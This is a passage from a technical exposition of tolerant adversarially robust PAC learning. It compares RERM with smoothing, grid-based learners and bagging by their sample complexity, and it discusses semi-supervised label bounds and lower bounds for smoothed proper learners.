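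If $\hat h$ is right on the whole net, it errs on less than a share $\eta$ of $\mathcal V(x)$, and therefore on less than a third of $\mathcal W(z)$ for every $z$ in $\mathcal U(x)$. The smoothed classifier is then right at every allowed perturbation. Writing $\mathrm{sm}(\hat h)$ for it, we get

$$R_{\mathcal U}(\mathrm{sm}(\hat h))\;\le\;R_{\mathcal C}(\hat h)\;\le\;R_{\mathcal V}(\hat h).$$

The gap between training and expected loss may be large for $\mathcal V$, but it is small for the finite sets $\mathcal C(x)$. In the realizable setting, $\hat h$ has zero training loss on $\mathcal V$ and so on $\mathcal C$, and its expected loss on $\mathcal C$ is small once the number of examples reaches

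$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\big(\ln d+n\ln(1+1/\gamma)\big)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The nets appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct them. The argument also covers arbitrary perturbation sets of bounded diameter, expanded by a fixed distance, as long as each small ball fills a minimum share of the expanded set.

For the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM on the nets instead of the full balls, and they regret that this learner has to know the nets. The sandwich lemma removes this requirement if we take the loss on $\mathcal V$ as the strict loss, the loss on $\mathcal C$ as the middle one and the robust loss of the smoothed classifier as the weak one. It implies that plain RERM on the larger balls, followed by smoothing, comes within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*_{\mathcal V}$ from the same number of examples with $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator.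 The pseudocode in the paper's appendix runs RERM on the full balls, contrary to the accompanying text, and this version also works.

The same paper also gives a learner that uses a fixed grid, fine enough that every point is within $\gamma r$ of a grid point. The learner runs RERM on the grid points in each larger ball and gives every other point the label of its nearest grid point. If this classifier errs at a point within $r$ of $x$, the RERM hypothesis errs at a grid point within $(1+\gamma)r$ of $x$, so the same chain of inequalities holds in both settings. The grid removes the term $\ln d$ from the bound, which Ashtiani and colleagues count as an advantage, but a rectangular grid replaces it with $n\ln n$, which is larger for most classes.

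### How close to proper?

Ashtiani and colleagues call their learners "almost proper" because the output is a smoothed version of a single member of $\mathcal H$. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier, because the majority label over a ball is the label at its centre, except for ties on the boundary. The learner is then fully proper. For the class with isolated errors, the smoothed classifier is right everywhere near the data, while every member of the class errs somewhere near it.

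An exact majority over a ball is usually hard to compute, but random sampling approximates it well. On points where the proof applies, $\hat h$ errs on less than a third of $\mathcal W(z)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority vote over 125 random points from $\mathcal W(z)$ is then wrong with probability below 1/1000. This assumes the adversary picks $z$ before the random draws. This method stores only one model but evaluates it 125 times per prediction.

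The unsmoothed hypothesis $\hat h$ also has a guarantee, but against a weaker adversary. Ashtiani and colleagues compare tolerance with the smoothed analysis of algorithms, which adds random noise to a worst-case input. Suppose the adversary chooses $z$ within $r$ of $x$, and noise then moves $z$ to a random point of $\mathcal W(z)$. Wherever $\hat h$ is right on the net, this adversary succeeds with probability below 1/3. A finer net lowers this bound to any $\rho>0$ but adds a term $d\ln(1/\rho)$ to the number of examples. RERM on the larger balls is therefore a proper learner for every VC class if random noise, rather than the adversary, determines the last small step of the perturbation.

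### Fewer labels

Tolerance also simplifies learning from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples. Earlier work by Attias, Hanneke and Mansour showed that the number of labels can depend on a smaller quantity than $d$. In the tolerant setting, this quantity is the largest number of points that $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way while keeping each point's label constant on its whole larger ball. It can be much smaller than $d$ because points with overlapping balls can't take opposite labels. For example, suppose the inputs lie in $[0,1]$ and each hypothesis equals $+1$ on a union of up to 50 intervals. Then $d=100$, but if the larger balls have radius 0.06, the quantity is at most 9.

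In the realizable setting, Ashtiani and colleagues go through all labellings of the unlabelled sample, run RERM on each with the larger balls, and keep the hypotheses that have zero robust loss. Sauer's lemma limits how many remain, and one of them is close to perfect if the unlabelled sample is large enough. The labelled examples then only have to select a good hypothesis from this list, and the learner returns its grid version. If $v$ is the smaller quantity and $m_u$ the number of unlabelled examples, order $(v\ln m_u+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ labels are enough. (The theorem prints $\varepsilon^2$, its proof $\varepsilon$. For a finite list with one nearly perfect member, $\varepsilon$ is enough.)

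When no hypothesis is perfect, the learner prunes its list. If two hypotheses agree at every unlabelled point where both are constant on the surrounding ball, it keeps the one that is constant on the balls around more points. This gives a robust risk of at most three times the benchmark, plus $\varepsilon$. With a benchmark of 0.05, the bound is 0.15 even with unlimited data. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour had proved that, in general, no learner can match the best hypothesis with so few labels. The method is also simple to describe but takes a lot of computation, since it calls RERM $2^{m_u}$ times.

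### After the 2026 bounds

For sample size alone, improper learners no longer have any use for tolerance. Montasser compares bagging directly with the 2025 smoothing bound and notes that both $n$ and $\gamma$ disappear. Hanneke and Shaeiri achieve the ordinary rate in the agnostic setting too, also without tolerance. Smoothing still has the advantage of needing only one RERM, where bagging may need order $d^*$. In the realizable setting with balls, and up to logarithmic factors, the learners compare as follows:

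| Learner | Benchmark radius | Examples | RERM calls | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RERM on larger balls, $\alpha$-regular class with $\alpha\le\gamma r/2$ | $(1+\gamma)r$ | $d\,n\ln(1+r/\alpha)/\varepsilon$ | 1 | member of $\mathcal H$ |
| RERM and smoothing | $(1+\gamma)r$ | $d\,n\ln(1+1/\gamma)/\varepsilon$ | 1 | smoothed member of $\mathcal H$ |
| Bootstrap bagging | $r$ | $d/\varepsilon$ | order $d^*$ | majority vote |

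The factor $n\ln(1+1/\gamma)$ is large for images. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, if the perturbation budget is 8 steps for the learner and 9 for the benchmark, then $\gamma$ is 1/8 and the factor is about 6,750.

A better proof alone wouldn't remove the factor. If the private error balls in the earlier class have radius $\gamma r$, a hypothesis that errs on such a ball still errs at its centre after smoothing, so the lower bound for proper learners also applies to every learner that returns a smoothed member of the class. For these images, at least $4^{3072}$ error balls fit around each data point, so every such learner has expected robust risk of at least 1/4 after 2,200 examples for some choice of the hidden set. The class has VC dimension 1, so binomial bagging reduces the expected robust risk to 0.1 with 480 examples, whatever the dimension of the images.

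Ashtiani and colleagues ask whether the dependence on $n$ can disappear at $\gamma=1$, as it does for the 2021 learner that is given the test points in advance. Bagging now achieves this for improper learners in general, but smoothing a single RERM cannot. In high dimensions, Euclidean balls of radius $r$ barely overlap even if their centres are only $r$ apart, and exponentially many such centres fit within $r$ of a data point. If each hypothesis errs on one of these balls except where it overlaps the others, the same construction shows that the number of examples the smoothed RERM needs must still grow in proportion to $n$.
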